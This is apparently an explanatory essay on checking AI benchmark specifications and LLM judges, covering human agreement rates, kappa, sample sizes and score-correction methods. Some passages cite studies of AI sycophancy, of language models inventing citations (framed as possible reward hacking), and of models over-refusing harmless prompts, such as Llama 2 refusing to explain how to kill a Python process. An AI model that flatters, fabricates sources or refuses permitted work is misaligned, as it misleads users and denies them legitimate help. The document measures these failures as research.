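Some specifications describe things that most people know from experience. *STRIDE* (Ni, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for programs that simulate how pedestrians move in a described scene, such as a crowd leaving a station. A language model wrote the questions and the expected answers, which are ranges for quantities such as walking speed. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, answered 350 questions about 56 scenes and agreed with the expected answers 80% of the time.

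They agreed less with each other, on 66% of items according to the main text and 76.6% according to a breakdown by type of crowd. People would be expected to agree more with the benchmark than with each other if the benchmark usually contains the most common answer, so the gap need not be suspicious. For example, if each person independently gives that answer 80% of the time, they match the benchmark 80% of the time, but two people both give it only 64% of the time, though they will occasionally share another answer too.

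These annotators are well qualified to judge how fast commuters walk, but few of them can have seen a crowd flee from an explosion, so their agreement on such scenes may only show that people imagine them in similar ways. Ni and colleagues also scored the movements of real people, a check that doesn't depend on opinion. Twelve recordings from a festival of lights in Lyon averaged 0.943 out of 1, but only 0.452 when scored against descriptions of other types of crowd. Whoever wrote the refund set could do something similar with old requests that experienced employees handled correctly, since any that fail will point to a faulty specification or judge. But this covers only situations with good records, and Ni and colleagues' recordings of real people contain no emergencies.

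Other checks depend on the authors' own labels. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, studied whether models that have just refused a large request are more likely to grant a smaller one. Two judge models decided whether each response complied. One author then labelled 100 responses from the screening stage without seeing the judges' labels, and matched them 91.0% of the time. This figure covers only responses on which the two judges agreed, so it probably excludes the hardest ones to label. One reviewer's labels also can't show whether another person would draw the line between partial and full compliance in the same place.

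In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to test for a behaviour such as sycophancy. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. To check the judge, they write, "we hand-labeled a set of 40 transcripts", so the labellers came from the team that built the tool. They don't say how many people labelled the transcripts or what those people saw. They say they labelled the transcripts "independently", which probably means without using the judge's scores, but could mean that several people worked separately. Either way, the labellers may have had the same definitions as the judge, so this can't be counted as an independent end-to-end check.

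The rank correlation between the human scores and those of Claude Opus 4.1 was 0.86. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The correlation could well be lower in ordinary use, because the team chose transcripts to cover the range of scores, and clear extremes are easy to rank. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by looking at the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models with the highest correlations.

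A correlation also can't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. A judge that scored every transcript one point higher than people did could correlate perfectly with them, yet put more transcripts over the threshold of 7 that Bloom uses to count a behaviour as present. Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high, and found that people and Opus agreed most often in the low and high groups.

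| Study | Check | Reviewers | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Specification check, by approval | Two of eight annotators per case | 100 cases | Both confirmed the behaviour in 84 |
| Min and colleagues | Judge check | The same annotators, using the rubric | 84 responses | 81.0% agreement with the judges |
| Li and colleagues | Specification check, by answering again | Three graduate students | 50 unsafe records | 60% to 72% agreement with the failure labels |
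| Ni and colleagues | Specification check | 50 paid annotators | 350 questions | 80% agreement with the expected answers |
| Zhou and colleagues | Judge check | Two annotators, using the rubric | 185 responses | Judges matched 182 and 183 refusal labels |
| Jordan | Judge check | One author | 100 responses | 91.0% agreement where the two judges agreed |
| Gupta and colleagues | Probably a judge check | The team, number not given | 40 transcripts | Rank correlation of 0.86 |

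None of these studies clearly includes an end-to-end check by independent reviewers, so a phrase like "validated against human judgement" usually needs a closer look before anyone treats it as support for the specification. The lack of such checks is understandable, because these reviewers need more expertise and time than people who apply a finished rubric.

### High agreement with a useless judge

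The 81.0% agreement in the study by Min and colleagues is less impressive than it sounds, because people passed only 16.7% of the responses. A program that failed every response would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time, slightly more often than the actual judges did.

People gave 168 ratings, two for each of the 84 responses, and 28 of them were passes. The judges also passed the response in 17 of those 28 cases. But they passed it in another 21 cases where the person had failed it, so people rejected more than half of the judges' passes. Kappa between the judges and the human raters was 0.40.

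Min and colleagues point out that the two annotators agreed with each other no better, with the same 81.0% and a kappa of 0.31. By the published rates, the annotators agreed on passing only six responses and disagreed on 16. The judges may therefore be about as good as a single annotator, but that is a low standard here. The complaints about unclear score boundaries suggest that the rubrics caused part of the disagreement.

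The problem is just as serious when almost everything passes. In this invented example, 96 of 100 refund responses are acceptable:

| | Judge that passes everything | Judge that catches every bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable responses passed | 96 of 96 | 92 of 96 |
| Unacceptable responses failed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Agreement with the reviewers | 96% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.65 |

A report that contains only the 96% can't distinguish these two judges.

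The share of bad responses can also differ greatly within one study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a judge with web search to measure how often language models invent sources. The measured rate rose from 4.8% before post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) to 56.7% after it. If these rates are right, a judge that called everything genuine would be correct about 95% of the time on the raw models and 43% of the time on the post-trained ones. On a sample taken mostly from raw models, this judge would have high accuracy without detecting any invented sources.

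Naboulsi checked the judge against the hand labels of one person who had not seen its verdicts, and acknowledges that agreement between people can't be measured with a single annotator. Naboulsi deals better with the direction of the judge's errors. The judge's search worked poorly during part of the data collection, so it failed to confirm some sources that do exist, and Naboulsi treats the rates from that period as upper bounds. Readers can make this kind of correction only if they know which way a judge errs, so a judge check should report the false-fail and false-pass rates separately.

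When failures are rare, reviewers should see a larger share of the failures than of the passes. Suppose the judge passes 180 of the 200 refund responses and fails 20. The reviewers look at 50 of the passes, chosen at random, and all 20 failures. They reject two of the passes (4%) and accept five of the failures. If 4% of all 180 passes are wrong, that makes about seven wrong passes. Adding the five wrong failures gives about 12 wrong verdicts, or 6% of the 200.

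The agreement rate is 94%, but the judge's two error rates differ widely. It wrongly fails five of about 178 acceptable responses, a false-fail rate of roughly 3%, and wrongly passes seven of about 22 unacceptable ones, a false-pass rate of roughly 32%. The false-pass rate is very uncertain because it depends on just two rejected passes, so the author should have more passes reviewed before relying on it.

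### How many cases to check

The sample for a specification check has to be large enough to rule out an error rate that would matter. These intervals assume that the reviewers are right and that the sample is a small random part of a much larger set:

| Cases checked | Faulty specifications found | 95% interval for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 3.5% to 25.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
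| 400 | 40 | 7.4% to 13.3% |
| 30 | 0 | Up to 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | Up to 3.0% |
| 400 | 0 | Up to 0.7% |

The rows with faults use Wilson's method, which works better for small shares than the usual textbook formula. When reviewers find no faults, the upper limit is the error rate p at which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time. For 100 cases this is

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

which gives p = 0.03. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same answer. A clean sample of 100 therefore can't support a claim that fewer than 1% of the specifications are wrong.

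Min and colleagues found 16 cases that their two annotators didn't both confirm, which gives an interval of about 10% to 24% for the share of doubtful cases. Across all 4,125 cases in their benchmarks, that would be between about 400 and 1,000 cases.

The refund set has 200 cases, so a sample of 100 covers half of it and leaves less uncertainty than the table gives. If five specifications were faulty, a random half would miss all of them about 3% of the time, and if four were faulty, about 6% of the time. Finding no faults in a sample of 100 makes it unlikely that the set has five or more, but it doesn't show that there are none.

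Small samples are riskiest when the author has made the same mistake repeatedly. A simple random sample of 30 refund cases has a 13% chance of missing all 12 cases with an opened, faulty item. If those cases are sampled as a separate group, reviewing just one is enough to reveal the mistake, provided the reviewer doesn't share the author's wrong belief. The author can then correct the other 11 without paying anyone to review them.

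## When qualified reviewers disagree about the right behaviour

Two reviewers who know the refund policy and have never met the author can still give different answers to the same case. One may have misread a date, or they may disagree about what a shop owes its customers. Asking a third person and keeping the majority answer produces a specification either way, but it doesn't show which of these caused the disagreement.

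### Four causes and their remedies

| Cause | Example | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | A reviewer reads 24 days as 34 and refuses a refund | The reviewer corrects the answer on a second look | Rate the case again |
| Unclear wording | One reviewer counts the lamp's 30 days from its own parcel, the other from the last parcel | Both cite the same clause but explain it differently | Rewrite the clause |
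| A missing fact | The record doesn't show whether a blender was opened, so one reviewer chooses a refund and the other store credit | Both give the same answer once they know the fact | Add the fact to the case |
| A difference of judgement | A customer asks whether a $12 warranty for a $25 kettle is worth buying. One reviewer wants the assistant to advise against it, the other wants it only to explain the terms | Both know the facts, agree on what the policy says and still disagree | Accept both behaviours, or have the policy's owner choose one openly |

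To find the cause, the author can ask each reviewer separately to look at the case again and give reasons, without mentioning that anyone disagreed. A reviewer who knows that a colleague chose differently may switch to avoid conflict, and the author could mistake this for correcting a slip. If the answers still differ, the author asks each reviewer which further fact would change their answer and how they would explain the clause to a new employee. If the reviewers still disagree after the author adds that fact and clarifies the clause, the disagreement is probably one of judgement.

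Rewriting a clause can also hide a difference of judgement. The shop's owner is entitled to decide when the 30 days start, so adding a sentence that states this resolves the disagreement about the lamp. However, a new rule that the assistant never comments on value for money would make both reviewers write the same answer about the warranty, but one of them would still think it was bad advice.

Having reviewers repeat some of their work shows how much of the disagreement comes from slips. Suppose two reviewers give different pass-or-fail verdicts in 20% of cases. A few weeks later, each grades 50 of the same cases again, and together they change 8 of those 100 verdicts. If D is the rate at which the reviewers disagree and q the rate at which they reverse themselves, the share of cases on which they hold consistently different views is

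d = (D − q) / (1 − 2q) = (0.20 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.14

Slips therefore account for about six of the 20 percentage points. The formula assumes that slips are independent and equally likely in both directions. With only 100 repeated verdicts, q could be anywhere from 4% to 15%, so d could be anywhere from about 17% down to 7%.

### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) investigates the sources of disagreement in a much larger set of human judgements. HealthBench includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each stating whether a response to a medical conversation meets one of 34 criteria. The judgements cover 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Together with the 77% pass rate, this disagreement rate implies a kappa of only about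 0.37.

The analysis codes each judgement as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and splits it into four parts:

judgement = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

A strict physician has a negative effect, and so does a criterion that responses seldom meet. The model estimates how much each kind of effect varies.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
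| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means that differences in how strict they are overall explain little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion's 15.8% share mostly reflects that some criteria are harder to meet than others. In separate models of whether physicians disagreed, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, so rewriting the most disputed criteria would probably not reduce disagreement much on its own.

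The model has no term for the case, so if both physicians agree that one response clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, the difference between the two responses still counts towards the 81.8% residual. That figure is therefore not the share of disagreement that comes from difficult cases.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. When two people each score a case 0 or 1, the variance within a case is on average half the rate at which pairs disagree. Physicians disagreed in about 22% of pairs, so the variance within a case is about 0.11. Differences in how strict the physicians were overall account for about 0.004 of that, which leaves about 0.106 for disagreement over particular cases, or 72% of the residual variance. The other 28% would be differences between cases that the physicians agreed about.

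Even the part that is disagreement could have very different causes. In 94.1% of cases exactly two physicians gave a verdict, so a split in those cases is one against one. If 20 physicians had graded the same response, they might have split ten against ten or 19 against one. No physician graded the same case twice, so the rate q in the formula above is unknown, and nobody can separate slips from lasting differences of opinion.

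Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that physicians being inconsistent with themselves could account for 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this on a study of pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice and, for one borderline diagnosis, agreed with themselves only 53% of the time. Borderline biopsies may be a poor guide to how consistently physicians grade text. They also call the limit on agreement "largely structural", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The features they tested predict disagreement poorly, but this would also happen if many of the disagreements were mistakes that physicians would correct on a second look.

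The evidence about missing facts is better. Physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation for 8,526 of the cases in a separate process.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed twice as often when the conversation left out something they could have known. They disagreed no more than usual when medicine had no firm answer, perhaps because physicians who don't know the answer can still agree that a response should admit the uncertainty. In another set of labels, disagreement was also higher when the conversation lacked enough context (35.3%) than when it had enough (25.8%).

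This supports adding facts to a case before arguing about it, though the gain may be smaller than the table suggests. The three groups contain different conversations, perhaps graded on different criteria, and the labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The labels also combine missing context with ambiguous phrasing, so their effects can't be separated. Medical uncertainty also differs from a difference of values, since two physicians may know exactly how risky a treatment is and still disagree about whether to recommend it.

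### When both verdicts are reasonable

Reviewers can also give different verdicts while holding the same opinion. If both consider a pass and a fail reasonable but the form allows only one, each has to pick, and they may pick differently. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this situation rating indeterminacy and shows that it can lead evaluators to choose the wrong LLM judge.

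Suppose the assistant refunds the lamp before the owner has clarified the policy, and ten reviewers grade the response. Three think only a pass is reasonable, one thinks only a fail is, and six would accept either. When the form requires a single verdict, all six choose "fail", because a mistaken refund costs the shop money.

| | Choose one | Select all that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who tick "pass" | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
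| Reviewers who tick "fail" | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Judge A passes the response and judge B fails it. Under forced choice, seven reviewers agree with B and three with A, so B looks like the better judge. When reviewers can select every reasonable verdict, nine accept A's verdict and seven accept B's, so A looks better. If the set contains many cases like this one, the author's choice of judge will depend on the form, even though the reviewers' opinions are the same under both.

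More reviewers wouldn't help. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes the forced choices on a case as

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of reviewers who hold each set of reasonable verdicts. In this case, 30% consider only a pass reasonable, 10% only a fail, and 60% both. E describes how slips change the set a reviewer reports, and F describes how a reviewer picks one verdict from that set. O is what the author sees, which is 30% passes and 70% fails. The author would see the same numbers if 30% of reviewers considered only a pass reasonable and 70% only a fail. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if reviewers never slip, the author can work out θ from O only if the form has a separate option for every possible set, such as "both are reasonable".

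The bias does the most damage when people and models break ties in opposite directions, such as when people choose the stricter rating if unsure and a model chooses the more lenient one. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, the judge chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using "select all" ratings. The typical loss may be much smaller.

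The earlier version's test on online comments shows how little forced choices can settle. People had rated whether each comment was toxic, but the data combine "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one category. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how many people in that category would also have accepted "toxic". They then counted how often each judge would make the same decision as people about whether to remove a comment.

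| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Claude was the better judge at assumed shares up to 20%, and Mistral was better from 30%. The swing is so large that Mistral may have called nearly every comment toxic, which would be correct under an assumption that counts nearly every comment as toxic. We can't tell from the existing ratings which assumption is right.

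Adding an option to the form is an easy remedy. In simulations, one rating per item on a form with an option for every possible set of verdicts was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form without one. Someone still has to decide what share of reviewers must accept a verdict before it counts as correct, and Guerdan and colleagues call this cutoff a policy decision. In the lamp example, both verdicts count as correct at a 50% cutoff, but only the pass does at 80%.

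With "select all", a judge gets credit for either verdict on the most disputed cases, so those cases no longer help distinguish good judges from bad ones. Some reviewers will also tick every box to avoid deciding, though requiring them to cite a clause for each tick makes this harder.

### Disputed labels for refusals

A "refuse" or "answer" label forces the author to choose between the two, and some of these choices are beyond dispute. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models on four benchmarks and found that Llama 2 refused the question "How do I kill a Python process?", which no sensible reviewer would want. In the same study, a user asks for reasons why pregnant women should have their partners make decisions for them. A model could refuse, or it could describe the arguments people make and explain what is wrong with them, but a two-way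 label allows only one of these responses.

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. It depends heavily on which benchmark supplies the prompts:

| Harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench | ToxiGen | XSTest | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 50.04% | 1.56% | 0.62% |
| Teuken-7B | 4.62% | 32.28% | 11.11% | 1.91% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 17.08% | 4.22% | 2.80% |
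| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 6.62% | 9.78% | 8.87% |

Airavata refuses about four times as often as Llama 2 on OR-Bench, whose prompts resemble dangerous requests, but much less often on XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones. A statement such as "this model over-refuses" is therefore incomplete without the name of the benchmark. These differences don't prove that the labels are wrong, because some benchmarks contain more provocative prompts.

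How prompts are selected can also raise the refusal rate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *FalseReject* that a fixed group of models refused an average of 6.20% of prompts in OR-Bench and 40.46% in their own dataset. But they had kept a prompt only if at least one model refused it. For their test set, they also chose prompts that annotators considered safe to answer "when sufficient context is provided". If a prompt lacks that context, refusing and answering may both be reasonable, and the remedy is to add it to the prompt.

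Al Hasan and Biswas had two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, classify every response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. On over-refusal, the two judges' results had a correlation of 0.990 and a kappa of 0.847. This agreement shows only that both can recognise a refusal, because labels in the benchmarks already specified which prompts were harmless.

The correlation fell to 0.356 for harmful compliance, which requires the judge to decide what counts as harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, one judge found harmful compliance in 0.11% of responses and the other in 1.12%, although they found almost identical over-refusal rates (8.61% and 8.71%). The judges differed mostly over responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a warning before the answer. The low correlation may exaggerate the problem, because many models had rates close to zero, which left little variation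 to correlate. A kappa would have helped, but the study doesn't give one for harmful compliance.

One author also checked 50 cases described as disagreements between the judges, and matched Llama's label in 47 and Qwen's in 41. If the judges had disagreed in every case, the author could have matched only one of them each time, for at most 50 matches in total, not 88. The judges must have agreed on at least 38 of the 50 cases, so the check is little help in deciding which judge handles disputed responses better.

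Unclear wording could explain much of the disagreement about harm. The judges' instructions define unsafe compliance as generating, agreeing with or assisting in "toxic, harmful, or discriminatory content", and don't cover partial help. An author could add a rule for answers with disclaimers and have both judges grade the same responses again. If the judges still disagreed, the author would have to consider whether they apply different standards of harm, as people do.

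Zhang and colleagues treat partial help as a separate category and count it as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.53% of their harmless prompts in the two-way classification, but 99.66% of its responses passed once safe partial help counted. The broader standard scores careful answers more fairly, but a model that gave a cautious half-answer to every prompt would get full marks on both kinds.

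### One declared standard or several accepted behaviours

An author can legitimately impose a standard as long as they declare it. The shop's owner, for example, can impose one answer for the lamp even if the reviewers never agree. A pass then means the same thing in every case, and anyone who dislikes the standard can read it and discount the score. A researcher can likewise impose a standard by stating that a benchmark measures refusals under one particular safety policy.

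However, readers may see a score called "safety" or "medical accuracy" without the appendix that declares the standard. A declared standard is also fair only to a model that receives it. The refund assistant gets the amended policy, but a general-purpose model cannot know whether a given benchmark's author wants a flat refusal or partial help, so its score depends partly on how well it guesses.

Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the full distribution of physicians' verdicts, so that a benchmark can distinguish a model that made a mistake from one that agreed with a minority of physicians. This argument is strong when the score is used to support a claim about good medicine in general, because no single author has the authority to define good medicine.

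But the stored verdicts also contain slips and guesses about missing facts. A benchmark that keeps every one-against-one split from HealthBench may be recording one physician's tired mistake alongside another's considered opinion. The author still selects the reviewers and sets the cutoff. And a product has to settle on one behaviour, such as refunding the lamp or refusing to.

Whether to accept one behaviour or several should probably depend on whether the author has the authority to decide which is right. A company that tests its assistant against its own rules has that authority, so it should settle disputed cases in its policy and accept one behaviour. A benchmark that claims to measure safety or medical quality in general should accept every behaviour that a stated share of qualified reviewers considers reasonable, once the author has resolved disagreements caused by slips, unclear wording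 or missing facts. If one of the defensible behaviours could do serious and lasting harm, the author can accept only the more cautious one, and should say why.

Reporting both scores takes little extra work. Suppose an assistant passes 176 of the 200 refund cases under the author's standard, and at least half the reviewers considered its response reasonable in 9 of the 24 cases it failed. It scores 88% by the declared standard and 92.5% by the broader one. As with other changes to the specifications, the author has to mark the disputed cases before running the models under comparison.

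## Calculating how specification errors change scores and rankings

An author who knows that some specifications are wrong still has to calculate how much the errors change a model's score and whether they could rank the wrong model first. Both effects depend on the false-fail rate (how often acceptable responses fail) and the false-pass rate (how often unacceptable responses pass).

### The expected score

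Let θ be the true share of acceptable responses, a the false-fail rate and b the false-pass rate. The passes consist of the acceptable responses that survive and the unacceptable ones that slip through, so the expected score is

p = (1 − a)θ + b(1 − θ)

Suppose a refund assistant responds acceptably 90% of the time. The judge applies the specifications perfectly, but errors in the specifications cause it to fail 15% of acceptable responses and pass 5% of unacceptable ones. Out of 1,000 responses, 900 are acceptable, and 765 of those pass. Five of the 100 unacceptable ones also pass, so the score is 77.0%.

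These errors compress the range of scores, so that an assistant that is always right would score 85% and one that is always wrong would score 5%. Models score too low if their true accuracy θ is above b/(a + b), which is 25% here, and too high if it is below. This threshold can be much higher. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a = 10% and b = 30%, which overstates the accuracy of every model that is right less than 75% of the time.

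### Adding the judge's errors

Now suppose the judge also reverses 3% of verdicts at random. An acceptable response fails if the specification is wrong and the judge follows it, or if the specification is right and the judge slips:

a = 0.15 × 0.97 + 0.85 × 0.03 = 17.1%

b = 0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.7%

The assistant that is right 90% of the time now scores 0.829 × 0.9 + 0.077 × 0.1, or 75.4%. Specification errors lower its score by 13 points and the judge's errors by only another 1.6, so a perfect judge would recover little of the loss.

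This calculation assumes that the judge makes errors equally often whether the specification is right or wrong. That may not hold for real judges, because some override reference answers they classify as false. If the judge detected half of the wrong specifications and graded those responses correctly, a would fall to 9.8% and b to 5.3%, and the assistant would score 81.7% with the same faulty specifications. Estimating a and b directly, from an end-to-end check by reviewers who haven't seen the specifications, is therefore safer than multiplying separate rates for the specification and the judge.

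### Correcting the score

Anyone who knows a and b can solve the formula for the true share:

θ = (p − b) / (1 − a − b)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. People and the judge both grade a calibration set of responses, and comparing their verdicts gives estimates of a and b.

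The result depends on what the people were told to do:

| Who labels the calibration set | a | b | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who apply the author's specifications | 3% | 3% | (0.754 − 0.03) / 0.94 = 77.0% |
| Independent reviewers who haven't seen them | 17.1% | 7.7% | (0.754 − 0.077) / 0.752 = 90.0% |

Reviewers who follow the specifications disagree with the judge only when the judge misapplies them. Correcting the score with their labels therefore removes only the judge's errors and gives 77.0%, the score a perfect judge would have given with the same faulty specifications. A report could call either figure "bias-corrected", and readers could not tell from the arithmetic which one it was. Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth and assume that people have settled any disagreements, so their method corrects scores to whatever standard the labellers used.

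### When the correction fails

The calibration responses must be labelled correctly, and the two error rates must be the same for them as for the test responses. The rates can differ if the test responses are longer, hedge more, or concern a different part of the policy.

The denominator, 1 − a − b, is known as Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluation. In the refund example J is 0.752, so an error of one point in the raw score becomes 1.3 points in the corrected score. If a and b are both 45%, J is 0.1 and the same error becomes ten points. If a + b equals 1, J is 0, which means that verdicts are unrelated to quality, every model has the same expected score, and no correction is possible.

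For the assistant that is right 90% of the time, overestimating a by one point raises the corrected score by about 1.2 points, while overestimating b by one point lowers it by only 0.13 points. The difference arises because a applies only to acceptable responses, which are nine times as common as unacceptable ones. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) derive the same ratio for a related method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. When a model is good, most of the calibration effort should go into measuring how often acceptable responses fail.

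The correction can give an impossible score. With the refund rates, a model that scored 88% would have a corrected score of 107%. Chance can cause this when a model is nearly perfect and the sample is small. Otherwise the rates probably don't apply to that model, and an author who reports 100% instead of 107% hides evidence of the problem.

### Intervals and prediction-powered inference

A corrected score is uncertain because of the limited number of test responses and because a and b are themselves estimates. If the judge grades n test responses and the calibration set contains m₁ acceptable and m₀ unacceptable responses, the variance is approximately

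Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + θ²a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²b(1 − b)/m₀] / (1 − a − b)²

The usual interval around a raw score uses only p(1 − p)/n. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels, with a = 10% and b = 30%. The usual 95% interval almost never contained the true share, except at a few values of θ. The interval based on the full formula contained it about 95% of the time.

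They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. But in that example the judge passes 30% of responses, which equals its false-pass rate, so the corrected score is zero and the interval can't extend below zero. If the same judge passed 70%, their formula would give an interval about 17 points wide from 200 labels, even with unlimited test responses.

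Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's score with the human labels, without estimating a and b. Suppose independent reviewers label a random 200 of the assistant's responses and pass 180 of them, while the judge passes 151 of the same 200, so the judge's pass rate is 14.5 percentage points too low. If the judge passes 75.0% of another 2,000 responses, PPI adds the 14.5 points and estimates a pass rate of 89.5%.

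A refinement called PPI++ starts from the reviewers' own average and lets the judge adjust it:

θ = human average + λ × (judge's score on the other responses − judge's score on the labelled ones)

The weight λ is small when the judge's verdicts predict the human verdicts poorly. In the refund example, the best value is about 0.33, so the estimate is 90% + 0.33 × (75.0% − 75.5%), or 89.8%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. Applied to the refund assistant, the published variance formulas give these margins:

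| Method, with 200 human labels and 2,000 further verdicts from the judge | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.2 points |
| PPI | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.6 points |

Two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than the human labels alone, and PPI++ improves precision only as much as about 66 more human labels would. The Rogan–Gladen correction is worthwhile only if the evaluation is much more accurate. Lee and colleagues derive a condition which implies that, if a and b are equal and the model is right 90% of the time, both rates must be below about 7%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

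Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes to compare Claude Opus 4 with three other models, giving each method 10% of the human votes. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, making them almost uninformative, while those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. Under the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval at most about 26 points wide, so these judges seem to have added no information.

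Ruling out implausible error rates can help when there are few labels. Shen and colleagues estimate θ, a and b together, but restrict a and b to ranges that the human labels support. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Applying the method separately to responses on which the judge was more or less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but the method introduces a small bias if the ranges exclude the true rates.

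### How errors change a ranking

If two models have the same error rates, the gap between their scores is

p_A − p_B = (1 − a − b)(θ_A − θ_B)

Suppose assistant A is right 90% of the time and assistant B 85%. With a = 17.1% and b = 7.7%, they score 75.4% and 71.6%. The gap shrinks from five points to about 3.8, but A still scores higher, as the better model always does in expectation when a + b is below 1. Detecting the smaller gap requires more cases. If each assistant gets its own random sample, a 95% interval around the expected gap excludes zero with about 330 cases per assistant when there are no errors, and about 1,060 with these errors.

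Unequal rates can reverse the order. Suppose the judge is perfect and nothing passes wrongly, but the specifications fail 20% of A's acceptable responses and only 5% of B's:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of acceptable responses | 90% | 85% |
| False-fail rate | 20% | 5% |
| Score | 72% | 80.75% |

Much less would be enough. With B's rate at 5%, A falls behind as soon as its own false-fail rate exceeds about 10.3%.

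Two models can have different error rates under the same specifications because the rates depend on how each model responds in the cases where the specification is wrong. In the refund set, the author wrongly required store credit in 12 cases with an opened, faulty item. Suppose model A correctly gives a full refund in all 12, while model B makes the author's mistake and gives store credit. A has 180 acceptable responses out of 200, but 12 of them are marked wrong, so it scores 84% instead of 90%. B has 170 acceptable responses, but 12 unacceptable ones are also marked correct, so it scores 91% instead of 85%. B therefore appears to lead by seven points when A is actually five points ahead.

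When each case has one pass-or-fail verdict and the judge is perfect, a faulty specification changes each model's total by at most one. If a share f of the specifications is faulty, each model's score can be wrong by at most f, and the gap between two models by at most 2f. For example, if 6% of the specifications are faulty, their errors can't have reversed a lead of more than 12 percentage points.

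An author can use this limit after checking only the specifications, without human labels for responses. It is very cautious because it allows for the worst case, in which one model is right and the other repeats the author's mistake in every faulty case. It is also of little use when f is uncertain. If reviewers find ten faulty specifications in a sample of 100, the upper end of the interval for f is 17.4%, and only a gap of more than about 35 points would be safe.

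### An effect that relabelling nearly removed

Unequal errors have distorted a real comparison of 26 models. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked the models survey questions about values in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. They defined each model's "safety tax" as its refusal rate on sensitive questions minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. A small language model, Gemma-3-4B, judged which responses were refusals.

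Three people then read 500 responses that the judge had labelled as refusals. They decided by majority vote that 136 contained a substantive answer. A typical one began with a disclaimer about lacking specific data and then gave an estimate of "3" on the survey's scale. A rule-based screen had flagged nearly the same number of responses, and the reviewers confirmed 89% of its flags. Zahraei and colleagues applied the screen to all 218,901 supposed refusals and relabelled the 36.5% that it flagged.

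| Difference in refusal rates | Before relabelling | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| FANAR-1.9B | 20.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 27.3 points | 11.6 points |
| Average of 26 models | 7.3 points | 6.2 points |

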